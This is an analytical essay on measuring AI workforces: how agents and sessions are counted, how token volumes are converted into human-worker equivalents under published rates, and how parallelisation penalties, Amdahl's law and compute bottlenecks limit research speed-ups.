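Fresh context windows leave the average number of instances running at once unchanged, because the laboratory starts four times as many instances and each lasts a quarter as long. Only the number of instances started each day would rise, from 6,000 to 24,000.

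Keeping sessions open while an experiment runs quadruples the count to 4,000, although only 1,000 are working. The laboratory's bill might cover only the working sessions. TrueFoundry, a software vendor, reports that Anthropic charges $0.08 per session-hour for agents that it hosts, and only while a session is running. If the service treated the 12-hour wait as idle, the laboratory would pay for 24,000 session-hours a day, although its sessions were open for 96,000.

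### How often this happens in practice

Claude Code makes it easy to split work among agents. Anthropic's documentation describes a command that divides one large code change among 5 to 30 subagents, and workflows in which a script directs the agents. With agent teams, Claude chooses the number of teammates unless the user specifies it, so a new version of the model can change the number of agents on the same task.

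Assigning several agents to the same problem is also a documented practice. Anthropic recommends agent teams for finding the cause of a fault when nobody knows where to look, with each teammate testing a different explanation and trying to disprove the others. It warns that a single agent tends to settle on the first plausible explanation. Most of these teammates will pursue a wrong explanation, which is useful work, but their number is not evidence of extra output. Teammates also stay running after they finish, even when the display hides them.

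The size of an AI workforce can differ greatly depending on whether we count agents or sessions. Morph's *Claude Code Agent Teams* (2026), a software vendor's guide, describes a project to write a C compiler, a program that turns code into a form computers can run. The project used 16 agents and about 2,000 sessions over two weeks, or about 125 sessions per agent. If every agent ran one session at a time without a break, the average session lasted about 2.7 hours by Little's law.

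The best public data on sessions come from developers' own machines. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026. It divides each session into the user's *requests*, and each request into the *steps* the agent takes to fulfil it, where each step is one model call. The mean session had 9.2 requests, but the median had one, and 1% of sessions had 137 or more. In total, the sessions contained about 39,000 requests and 357,000 steps.

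Sessions are therefore very unequal units. At list prices, the median session cost $0.61, the average $9.70, and the most expensive 1% at least $178. A count that weights all sessions equally could rise sharply if people opened many trivial ones, even though the total work would hardly change.

Zhu and colleagues also measured *compaction*, in which the agent program replaces a nearly full context with a summary and continues. They found 1,519 compactions, in 9.7% of sessions. Counting each one as the start of a new agent raises the count for Claude Code by 11%, from 2,676 to 2,960, and the count for Codex by 78%, from 1,589 to 2,824. The researchers attribute the difference to Codex's shorter context, so by this count a company that used Codex would seem to have many more agents than a similar company that used Claude Code.

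Compaction and subagents also affect estimates that start from token volumes. In the same data, 96% of the tokens that the models read were text reread from earlier in the session. Tom's Hardware reports the same proportion for a call-centre consultancy's use of Claude Code. Counting every token in Zhu and colleagues' data gives more than 20 times the volume of counting only new input and output. An analyst who divided token volumes by an assumed rate per agent would need to know whether that rate included reread tokens. The amount of rereading can also change without any change in the task, because it depends on how the agent program manages its context.

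Open sessions that are waiting are also common. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, examined 178,799 sessions from a single day of applications in everyday use and found that sessions often waited minutes to hours between steps, using no computing but keeping their stored text and files. The operator cannot treat such a session as finished, because the user may return.

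If all of these sessions started that day, an average of about 7,450 started each hour. Taking hypothetical durations, about 1,240 sessions would have been active at any moment if each was active for ten minutes, and 74,500 would have been open if each stayed open for ten hours. The number of sessions in a day is therefore a poor guide to how many are active at once.

Some waits occur in the middle of a task. Zhu and colleagues found that 4% of tool calls took longer than a minute, but these accounted for 85% of the time spent on tools. Chang and colleagues ran ten types of agent under controlled conditions, and in five of them tools and other software took at least as much of the running time as the model. For such agents, a faster model would reduce the count by less than the laboratory example suggests.

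The same model can run at different speeds. Anthropic offers a mode of Opus 4.6 that produces text 2.5 times as fast as the ordinary mode. If the laboratory switched to it and its agents spent no time on tools, each task would take 1.6 hours and the average would fall to 400.

Anthropic encountered the same difficulty when it measured how long Claude Code works before it stops. The median was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic cautions that duration is an imperfect measure of autonomy, because faster models and subagents shorten it while more ambitious tasks lengthen it. Little's law multiplies duration by the rate at which agents start to give the average number running, so the same factors affect any count of agents.

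### Would a fixed definition solve the problem?

A government could choose one definition and require every company to use it. It could, for example, count every session open at noon on the first of the month, including subagents. The OECD similarly recommends counting research staff on a fixed date. On this view, the choice of unit is arbitrary but harmless, because the useful information is in how the count changes over time.

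A fixed definition would help because companies would stop publishing launches one month and open sessions the next, and everyone would know whether subagents were included. But the counts would stay comparable over time only while the software was organised in the same way. If the laboratory adopted subagents, its official count would rise from 1,000 to 1,200, and if it then doubled its agents' speed, the count would fall to 600, although it would finish 6,000 tasks a day throughout.

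A headcount of people is more stable because one employee cannot be split into five for 48 minutes, and the length of a working day changes slowly. Agent software changes much faster. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that many of the previous year's most sophisticated agents, including Claude Code, had worked as a single conversation, and that systems of several agents were now running for hours. Claude Code's log entries have included subagent identifiers only since a particular version, so the same count cannot be made from older logs.

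The most stable of the six definitions may be the slot in a batch, counting only requests in progress, because it excludes waiting parent agents and idle sessions. The laboratory would then have about 1,000 agents whether or not it used subagents, refreshed their contexts or kept sessions open during experiments, assuming its agents spend little time on tools. But the count would still halve if the agents worked twice as fast, and triple if the laboratory made three attempts at every task. Correcting for speed and discarded work would turn the count into a measure of work or computing, which does not depend on what is called one agent.

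When statisticians change methods, they standardly use the old and new ones side by side for a time and then link the two series. A company that reorganises its agents could do the same by running both arrangements on similar tasks for a month and publishing the ratio of the two agent counts. This would work for an announced switch from single agents to teams, but less well for gradual changes, such as a new model that starts six subagents where its predecessor started four, because nobody would know when to begin the comparison.

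A legal threshold would give companies another reason to reorganise their agents. A company that had to report once it reached 1,000 open sessions could stay below that number by running fewer, faster agents, or by having one session do work previously divided among several. Another company might cross the threshold unintentionally by installing an update that opened more sessions.

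## How is machine work converted into a number of human workers?

One way around the question of what counts as one agent is to measure the work and ignore the agents. An analyst takes everything a company's models produce in a day and divides it by the amount that matches one person's day:

human workers = machine work per day ÷ machine work equal to one human workday

The second quantity is the *conversion rate*. Analysts have derived it from how fast people think, how many tokens a model needs to finish a task, how much computing a brain does, how many hours of human work the machines replaced, and what the work costs. For the same company on the same day, these methods can give anywhere from about a hundred thousand to several hundred million workers.

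Denain, Ho and Sevilla applied several of these rates to OpenAI in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Epoch AI, October 2025). Their calculation is a good test case because they explain each step.

### OpenAI's output in tokens

Denain and colleagues first estimated how many tokens OpenAI's GPT-5 generated in a day. They did this in two ways.

One estimate starts from the number of chips. Press reports suggested that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100s and used about 44% of it, or about 480,000 H100s, to run models. Chips serving models reach only 5% to 30% of their theoretical speed, so the researchers estimated that these chips could perform about 10²⁵ operations a day. They guessed that GPT-5 uses between 50 billion and 300 billion of its weights for each token, at two operations per weight. Dividing the daily operations by the operations per token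 gives roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

The other approach starts from usage. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and the number was growing 5.8-fold a year, which implies about 4 billion a day by September. At 4,000 tokens each, those messages come to 16 trillion tokens a day. Adding a quarter for customers who use the model through their own software gives 20 trillion.

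Blending the two produced a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. As a check, the researchers compared this with Google, whose models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025, or more than 30 trillion a day. The comparison is loose because Google's count probably includes input text, while the OpenAI figure covers only text that GPT-5 generates.

### Human thinking speed

The simplest conversion treats a worker as someone who produces words:

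tokens per workday = words per minute × 4/3 × 60 × 8

People think far more than they say or write, so Denain and colleagues used a thinking speed of about 380 words a minute. At 4/3 tokens per word, that makes about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

The number of workers depends on which human activity the machine output is compared with. People read about 238 words a minute and type about 52, so the same output equals about 125 million workers at reading speed and about 570 million at typing speed. Nobody can say which figure is right, because much of a researcher's thinking is not in words.

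The amount of human thought that a token of model output is worth also varies from task to task. GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens to translate a text than a human translator would use in thinking, but it may write thousands of tokens of planning and failed attempts to fix a bug that a programmer would see at once. Denain and colleagues gave this as their reason for not relying on thinking speed alone.

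### Tokens needed to finish a task

The second rate uses tasks that people have been timed on. METR times skilled people on software tasks and then tests models on the same tasks. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour workday is therefore equivalent to 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day equal the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people.

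This rate is arguably a better measure of work because it is based on a finished product. But it covers only software tasks that GPT-5 could do.

Combining both rates, Denain and colleagues estimated a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median is near the middle of the task-based range, and the thinking-speed rate mostly raises the upper end of the interval. The estimate covers tasks that GPT-5 can already perform, and the researchers state explicitly that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million people.

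Even the low end would be far larger than the staff of the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI puts at around 10,000 people in total. But most of OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens went to customers. Running all its models took 44% of the company's chips. If it had used only 6% to run AI researchers, the share that Dean assumes for AI 2027, the 7 million would shrink to about 1 million.

There is little data for setting the task-based rate, as a 2026 attempt shows. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, first assumed about 140 million tokens per eight-hour workday. A reader then pointed the author to SemiAnalysis data on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 doing analysts' work, such as building financial models and turning spreadsheets into dashboards. A day of such work cost roughly $7 to $30, or 7 million to 30 million tokens at about $1 per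 million, and the author cut the central estimate to about 10 million.

These 10 million tokens are not comparable with Epoch AI's 800,000 to 8 million because most of them are reread text, which is also why they cost only $1. In Zhu and colleagues' coding sessions, reread text made up 96% of what the models read and increased the total volume more than twentyfold. If the analysts' sessions were similar, 10 million tokens would contain at most 500,000 new ones, less than the bottom of the range for GPT-5. Dividing OpenAI's 19 trillion generated tokens by 10 million would therefore understate the workforce at least twentyfold.

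### The computing power of a brain

Older forecasts often skip tokens and compare hardware with the brain:

workers = operations per second available ÷ operations per second of one brain

The usual estimate of the computation needed to match a human brain's performance comes from a 2020 report by Joe Carlsmith for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough, given the right software, which he warned may be very hard to create. OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day are about 1.2 × 10²⁰ a second, which by this estimate would match roughly 100,000 brains.

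Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its estimate of 7 million is only 70 times 100,000. A 500-fold gap would require an estimate of about 50 million workers. The one-line summary by Denain and colleagues also gives "tens of millions" of digital workers, so both figures may be left over from an earlier draft.

The two figures are also based on different working hours. The 100,000 brains run day and night, while each of the 7 million workers works eight hours a day. The same computing would supply about 350,000 brains working eight hours a day, which reduces the gap to about twentyfold.

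The rest of the gap comes from how little computing a language model needs for each token. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 could write between about 1,700 and 10,000 tokens a second with the computing power of one brain, while a person thinking at 380 words a minute produces about eight. Either the model's tokens carry much less thought than a person's, or the brain figure is far too high for the kind of work the model does. The brain rate cannot show which is true because it ignores the software. A company that replaced its model with a much better one on the same chips would still be counted as having 100,000 workers.

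### Hours of human work replaced

The most direct conversion leaves out the machine's inner workings:

workers = human hours that the finished tasks would have taken ÷ hours one person works

Suppose a company's agents finish 1,000 tasks in a week and an engineer would have needed four hours for each. That is 4,000 hours, or 100 engineers working 40-hour weeks. If reviewers reject 200 of the results, and another 300 are jobs that nobody would have paid an engineer to do, the remaining 500 tasks equal the work of 50 engineers.

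The practical way to estimate the human time for thousands of varied requests is to use another AI model. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) did this for users of Codex, its coding agent. A model read transcripts from a random 0.1% sample of individual users and estimated how long a person would need for each request. By May 2026, 80.6% of these users had made at least one request estimated to take a person more than half an hour, 70.2% had made one estimated at more than an hour, and 25.6% had made one estimated at more than eight hours. OpenAI calls the estimates directional rather than exact.

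These percentages can't be converted into a number of workers, because they show how many people made at least one long request, but not how many such requests there were or how often the agent succeeded. OpenAI also reports that by June 2026 the heaviest 1% of Codex users among its staff regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day, spread over several agents. At human speed and quality, 60 agent-hours would replace seven or eight people working eight-hour days. At four times human speed, they would replace 30. If the user threw most of the results away, they would replace perhaps one or two.

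The conversion also depends on which human would otherwise have done the work. More than a quarter of what OpenAI's business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding. An engineer might write a script in half an hour that would take a recruiter a week of learning, so an agent that writes it replaces either half an hour of the engineer's time or a week of the recruiter's.

### Cost against wages

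Spending on agents can be converted into a number of workers using either human wages or the cost of having agents do the same work, and the two methods give very different results. An hour of debugging by a software engineer costs $50 to $100. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-5 could do the same task for $1 to $10, at $10 per million output tokens. A company that spends $1 million a month on agents could instead have hired about 80 engineers, at $75 an hour for 160 hours each. But if agents can do each hour of human work for $1 to $10, the same budget buys the work of 625 to 6,250 engineers.

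The first number is what the buyer gave up, and it is a reasonable floor if the buyer is getting value for money. The second depends entirely on the token rate behind the $1 to $10, so it has all that rate's weaknesses.

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a blog post from March 2026, applies the cost method to the whole world. It defines a "digital employee" as an agent that writes 100 tokens a second for 160 hours a month, which comes to 57.6 million tokens. At $15 per million tokens, a typical price for leading models at the time, this costs $864 a month. The author put the big AI providers' yearly revenue at $90 billion, which would pay for 8.7 million such employees. At Claude Opus 4.6's price of $25, the number drops to 5.2 million. At the $0.42 price of DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, it rises to 310 million, although the author considers that model too weak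 for the job.

The post's main estimate, 6.8 million, comes from chips instead. The author assumes 6 million H200-equivalents worldwide, with 60% of them running models. A group of eight chips produces 3,000 tokens a second at its peak and half that on average, enough for 15 agents. The result looks close to the revenue estimate, but it counts agents that all work at the same moment, while the revenue method gives each one a 40-hour week. Since a week has 168 hours, agents working in shifts would bring the chip estimate to about 28 million. (Epoch AI's later figure of 33 million to 171 million agents for chips made through 2027 is again a count of agents running at once.)

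The post estimates that a digital employee produces 10 to 100 times as much as a person on code and documents, which would make 6.8 million digital employees equivalent to 68 million to 680 million people. The advantage disappears when the work requires clicking through ordinary desktop software. On OSWorld, a test of such tasks, the best agent succeeded 72.7% of the time against 72.4% for humans, but agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

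### Estimates from 2023 and 2024

This way of counting AI workers became widely known through a few short calculations, mostly in footnotes, of how many copies of a human-level AI could run soon after it was built.

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, reasoned in 2023 that a company could use the chips that had trained a model to run copies of it. He assumed that training GPT-4 took 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Using a rule of thumb that relates a model's size to its training data, he estimated that GPT-4 had half a trillion weights and so needed about 10¹² operations per token. The chips could therefore generate 3 million tokens a second. At 10 tokens a second per copy, a generous allowance for everything a person thinks, says and writes, OpenAI could run 300,000 copies.

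Davidson expected this number to grow with each generation. A model with ten times the weights, trained on ten times the data, needs 100 times the computing for training but only ten times as much for each token. The chips used to train each model could therefore run 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. If Epoch AI's guess of 50 billion to 300 billion active weights for GPT-5 is right, the weights did not grow tenfold, and each GPT-5 token took less computing than Davidson had assumed for GPT-4.

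Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, reached 100 million "human-researcher-equivalents" for 2027. He set out the calculation in a footnote to *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024):

1. A leading company will have tens of millions of chips equal to an A100, an older Nvidia chip, and each costs about $1 an hour.
2. GPT-4 Turbo costs $0.03 per 1,000 tokens, so a dollar buys about 33,000 tokens.
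3. The chips can therefore generate about 1 trillion tokens an hour.
4. A person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, which makes the output equal to nearly 200 million people working day and night.
5. Reserving half the chips for experiments leaves about 100 million.

The weakest part is the thinking speed, which Aschenbrenner calls a rough order-of-magnitude estimate. It is a fifth of the speed Denain and colleagues used. Step 2 also treats the price a customer pays as the cost of the computing, and step 3 assumes that the price per token of the best models stays about the same while they improve. He supported the step 3 assumption by noting that GPT-4 had become cheaper than GPT-3 had been at release.

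Aschenbrenner then estimated that the company could instead run 1 million researchers at 100 times human speed, using a formula for trading copies for speed. The formula replaces 125 copies with one that is 25 times faster, so he would need to start with about 125 million copies working at five times human speed. Those copies would already do the work of more than 600 million people. He seems to have used 100 million first as a measure of output and then as a number of copies, which overstates the fast workforce several times over.

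The most quoted version comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run "millions of instances" of it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and called the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Like Davidson, he assumes the training chips are reused, and he says the number of instances matches the size of chip clusters projected for about 2027. He bases the speed on the observation that models read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20.

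Multiplying the number of instances by their speed would give tens or hundreds of millions of human-equivalents. Amodei does not do this, with good reason. He notes that slow software and the physical world may hold the instances back, and writing a page quickly is a small part of most jobs. He does not have to discount for quality, because he defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields.

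A longer calculation, written for an AI safety course in 2024, compares five methods for estimating how many human-level AIs could run at once. All five use Epoch AI's projections of how much computing power companies would have. The table gives the results for 2030.

| Method | How it works | Human-equivalents in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | The computing for each token stays in the same proportion to the computing for training as in an earlier model | 8,000 to 90,000 using GPT-3's ratio, 52,000 to 5.9 million using GPT-4's |
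| Flat cost | A token takes the same computing as today, while the computing available grows with training runs | 6.1 billion |
| Brain | Each AI needs 10¹⁵ operations a second | 22 million |
| Chips | 100 million H100-equivalents each write about 2.6 tokens a second | 20 million to 225 million |
| Tokens per task | The AI needs 10 to 10,000 times as many tokens as a person for the same work | Any of the above, divided by 10 to 10,000 |

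The fixed-ratio method gives the same population however much computing a company has, because a bigger training run proportionally increases the computing needed to run each copy. It is the least favored method in the paper that presents it. The flat-cost method assumes that the computing needed per copy stays the same, and its result is about a thousand times the top of the GPT-4 range. Within the fixed-ratio and chip methods, the choice of human benchmark alone produces an elevenfold spread, from typing speed to Davidson's 10 words a second.

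### The same tokens at different rates

To make the published rates easier to compare, the table applies them all to the same output, OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025, and uses an eight-hour workday.

| Source of the rate | Tokens per hour of human work | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, thinking speed | 6,000 | 400 million |
| Epoch AI, thinking speed | 30,000 | 80 million |
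| Davidson, thinking, speaking and writing | 36,000 | 66 million |
| Epoch AI, finished tasks | 100,000 to 1 million | 24 million to 2.4 million |
| *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, an agent writing without pause | 360,000 | 6.6 million |

Aschenbrenner forecast about 24 trillion tokens a day for 2027, only slightly more than Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was generating in 2025. Almost all of the difference between his nearly 200 million workers and Epoch AI's 7 million therefore comes from how they convert tokens into workers.

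Token volumes have since grown a great deal. According to PitchBook's *Machine Economy Rising* (2026), Google processed 3.2 quadrillion tokens in May 2026, about 100 trillion a day. OpenAI processed more than 15 billion a minute through its API alone, or nearly 22 trillion a day. Google's volume converts to about 430 million workers at Epoch AI's thinking-speed rate, but only about 10 million at the forum post's rate of 10 million tokens a day per worker. The forum post's rate fits Google's total better because it counts reread text, as that total probably does, but neither rate accounts for how much of the traffic was work that a person would otherwise have done.

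### What the rates leave out

None of these rates accounts for the tasks that AI cannot do. Epoch AI points out that people can do many things that current models cannot, however much computing the models use. If agents do 70% of a job instantly and a person must do the other 30%, that person gets through at most 3.3 times as much work, however many agents the company runs. Aschenbrenner uses the same 70% example in Situational Awareness and accepts that anything short of full automation would leave human researchers as a major bottleneck. His figure of 100 million is for a later time, when AI can do the whole job, and applying his conversion to today's models ignores that condition.

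The rates also account poorly for failure. METR's time measurements usually refer to tasks that a model completes half the time. If an agent needs two attempts on average, a task that takes 1 million tokens per attempt takes 2 million in total, and the number of workers halves. Someone also has to check which attempt failed. If each check takes 15 minutes, two attempts at a one-hour task use half an hour of an engineer's time, so the agent replaces half an hour of work instead of a full hour. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* therefore suggests counting tokens per accepted output.

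Task length causes another error. Epoch AI multiplies the tokens for a one-hour task by eight to get a workday, but an eight-hour task usually involves more planning, more text to keep track of and more backtracking than eight separate one-hour tasks. The forum post cites METR's tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, in which the model seemed to need a budget of tens of millions of tokens to handle tasks of only a few hours. The budget was a limit, so the model may have needed fewer tokens. Still, a token rate based on short tasks probably overstates how many people the same tokens could replace on long ones.

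The count also depends on the assumed working hours. Epoch AI's figure of 7 million workers is based on eight-hour days with no weekends. That is equivalent to about 2.3 million people working at any one moment, or 9.8 million people working 40-hour weeks. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the token rates.

The token rates also go out of date. Suppose a new model needs 250,000 tokens for a task that took its predecessor 1 million. If the company still generates 19 trillion tokens a day, it finishes four times as many tasks, but an analyst who keeps the old rate will report the same number of workers. Given how fast the cost of AI performance has been falling, a token rate measured on GPT-5 is unlikely to be right for a model released a year later.

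Tokens per hour of human time can rise as well as fall, because companies can use more efficient models to attempt harder work. The blog post on digital employees predicts that this will happen until about 2028, with better models costing as much per worker as the ones they replace. The forum post similarly suggests that early uses such as coding and financial analysis may be the easy cases, and that work requiring more judgment could need tens or hundreds of millions of tokens a day.

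## Is adding copies as good as making one researcher faster?

Converting AI output into an equivalent number of human workers ignores how a company divides the work among copies. A thousand copies at human speed and one copy at a thousand times human speed generate the same number of tokens in a day, so a conversion based on tokens counts them as the same number of workers. But they would probably not advance research equally fast, because many steps in research depend on earlier ones.

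Suppose a project consists of 20 experiments. Each takes an hour of thinking and then three hours of computing, and the company has enough chips to run all 20 at once. The table shows how long the project takes.

| | One researcher | 20 copies | One researcher, 20 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each experiment depends on the last | 80 hours | 80 hours | 61 hours |
| The experiments are independent | 23 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |

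Suppose a project needs 20 experiments, each taking one hour to design and three hours to run. If each experiment depends on the last, 20 copies save no time, because only one of them has anything to do at a time. A researcher who thinks 20 times faster cuts the design time from 20 hours to one but still waits 60 hours for the computer. If the experiments are independent and can run at the same time, one researcher at human speed gets the last result after 23 hours, while 20 copies can design all of them in the first hour. The faster researcher also finishes designing them in an hour, at three minutes each.

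In principle, making one researcher N times faster is at least as good as adding copies to make N, because the faster researcher can do the copies' tasks in turn, while N copies cannot shorten a sequence of dependent steps. Copies of the same model may also choose the same experiment, and the repeated result adds little. Copies have to keep one another informed, too. Ten copies form 45 pairs that might need to exchange messages, and 1,000 copies form 499,500. A shared notice board reduces the number of messages, but every copy still has to spend time reading it.

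### The penalty exponent

Forecasters often combine these losses into one formula:

speed of research = speed of each copy × (number of copies)^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) expresses the parallelisation penalty. If λ is 1, adding copies is as good as adding speed. The lower λ is, the less each extra copy contributes.

| Copies at human speed | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times as fast | 5.6 | 10 |
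| 1,000 | 32 | 178 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 32,000 | 1,000,000 |

By the first section's formula, the fraction of work lost grows with the number of copies. With λ at 0.75, ten copies lose 44% of their work and 1,000 copies lose 82%, so an analyst cannot apply the loss measured in a small team to a large one.

The exponent also affects how a company should use its chips. Dean's 1,000 chips can run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 75,000 copies at 230. With λ at 0.5, the smaller, faster workforce would advance research about twice as quickly, although it writes fewer tokens in total.

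Estimates of λ are weak. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, used 0.7 in a 2025 estimate of how far AI could speed up its own development, but he took the value from an earlier forecasting model by Tom Davidson. Greenblatt estimated that the quality-adjusted number of people working on language models doubles every year. With an exponent of 0.7, each doubling is worth as much as making the same staff 1.6 times faster.

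λ is hard to estimate from past research because growth models have a second unknown, β (beta), for how quickly ideas get harder to find as a field advances. When research effort and its results both grow at steady rates, the data determine only the ratio of λ to β. Epoch AI estimated that ratio at about 1.4 for computer vision, meaning that each doubling of research effort went with about 1.4 doublings in training efficiency. A λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.36 and a λ of 0.75 with a β of 0.54 both fit this estimate. For 1,000 copies, the first pair implies a 32-fold speed-up and the second a 178-fold one.

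Even a good estimate from past data would describe human researchers, and AI copies may divide up work much better or much worse than people do.

### Sped-up employees and parallel employees

Because of the penalty, a figure for AI labour is only clear if the kind of labour is specified. Greenblatt prefers to express it in sped-up employees, meaning how much faster a company's existing staff would have to work to match what the AI adds. The alternative is to count the extra employees, working in parallel at normal speed, who would be needed to match it.

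The exponent λ converts between employees' speed and their number. With λ at 0.7, making every employee ten times faster is worth as much as having 27 times as many employees, and having 1,000 times as many employees is worth as much as making each one 126 times faster. Greenblatt accepts that either unit would work, but he uses speed because AI can accelerate a company's employees and because the difference between serial and parallel work matters for progress.

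Suppose a company has 400 copies working at any moment, each as skilled as a human researcher and four times as fast. Multiplying copies by speed gives 1,600 people. But with λ at 0.7, one person working four times faster gets as much done as about seven people working in parallel, so the copies match about 2,900 such people. The same 400 copies also match one researcher working 265 times faster than normal.

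Officials may find a number of parallel employees easier to use, since they can compare it with the size of a company or a university department. Greenblatt's unit is more relevant to how fast research will go. Converting copies into speed, or speed into copies, requires the uncertain exponent λ. For example, a million slow copies convert to a speed-up of 1,000 if λ is 0.5 and 32,000 if λ is 0.75. If a company reported the number of copies and their speed separately, readers could apply their own exponent.

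### Amdahl's law

With a fixed exponent, more copies always help at least a little. But any part of a job that nobody can speed up sets a ceiling, as in the earlier example of agents that can do only 70% of a job. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the general formula:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the job that can go faster, and s is how many times faster that share goes. If 90% of a job can go 1,000 times faster, the whole job goes about 9.9 times faster. In a 40-hour week, 36 hours of work would shrink to about two minutes, but the rest would still take four hours.

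The ceiling matters even when almost all of a job can be divided. In an example from Vivek Kale's textbook *Digital Transformation of Enterprise Architecture* (Taylor & Francis, 2019), a program in which 99% of the code can run in parallel is only about 50 times faster on 100 computers.

AI companies already face this limit. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, and The Next Web reported that human review has become the constraint. Anthropic described this as a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

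The same law applies to copies and to speed, but with different values of p. Copies cannot speed up a chain of thoughts in which each depends on the last, so for copies the chain is a fixed part of the job. A faster researcher can speed up the chain but still has to wait for experiments to run. In the chain of 20 dependent experiments, thinking takes a quarter of the time, so even an infinitely fast researcher would finish only 1.33 times as fast.

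Amdahl's law also assumes the job stays the same. A company with abundant AI labor could redesign its research to need less waiting, for instance by running smaller experiments or stopping bad ones early. The main dispute about computing, discussed below, is how far such a redesign could go.

### Trammell's bounded parallelisability

Trammell applies a similar idea to whole fields of research, based on a difference between goods and ideas. A company that doubles its factories, staff and materials can make at least twice as many robots because it can do the same thing twice, but two research teams that independently design the same robot produce only one useful design. Extra researchers therefore speed up progress only if they can divide the research into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

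In standard growth models, enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast, even with diminishing returns. Trammell thinks this is implausible. His example is a robot factory trying to double its productivity in ten minutes by adding engineers. No number of today's engineers could do this with today's tools, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

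His model therefore adds a separate input, parallelisation technology, which includes agent teams and any other tool for dividing, coordinating and recombining research. At any time, progress is limited by whichever is scarcer, research effort or the ability to use that much effort at once. A field with a million automated researchers that could keep only 10,000 usefully busy would advance as if it had 10,000.

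What happens after AI automates research then depends on how quickly this ability improves. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If it improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the standard models are right, and they can predict an explosion in progress.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
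- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

For AI research, he identifies two sources of the limit. Experiments have *serial depth*, meaning that some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs in parallel but do not necessarily shorten each run. Researchers also have to make different plans, learn from each other's results and fit their work together.

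One reply is that AI copies should coordinate much better than people, because new copies can start with the same weights and context and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell accepts this and expects automation to cause a large one-time increase in the number of researchers a field can use. He argues that the number would still have a limit, which a fast-growing population of copies could reach. Some more optimistic readers expect future models to exchange their internal states directly instead of writing messages. That would remove much of the coordination overhead, but it would not reduce the number of research steps that must be done one after another.

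Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually be able to train teams of AI models whose members think more differently from one another than the members of human teams do.

The argument shows that a limit exists, but not where it is. Trammell wrote in July 2026 that how fast the limit rises had "barely been studied". He proposed giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Another option is to study past improvements to such a model and work out which ones researchers could have found at the same time and which only in sequence.

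### The limit set by computing for experiments

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and adding agents does not add chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note from the research organisation Forethought, examines whether this limit would prevent a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI algorithms at an accelerating pace without additional hardware.

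The usual argument borrows a formula that economists use for labour and capital, known as the CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"):

pace of progress = (α × computing^ρ + (1 − α) × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter α (alpha) sets the relative weight of computing, and Forethought assumes it is 0.5. The parameter ρ (rho) describes how easily labour can replace computing. If ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. If computing then stays fixed at 1 while labour grows without limit, the labour term shrinks to zero and the pace approaches α^(1/ρ). With ρ at −0.2, that ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32, which Forethought rounds to about 30. For several values of ρ, the table gives the ceiling and the pace the formula implies with 1,000 times today's labour.

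| ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's | 2 times today's |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | no limit |

Epoch AI used a study of US manufacturing whose results correspond to a ρ of about −0.4, which would limit progress to about six times today's pace. Forethought cites estimates from other parts of the economy between −1.2 and −0.15. This kind of limit applies to any kind of labour, so a company could not avoid it by running fewer, faster copies.

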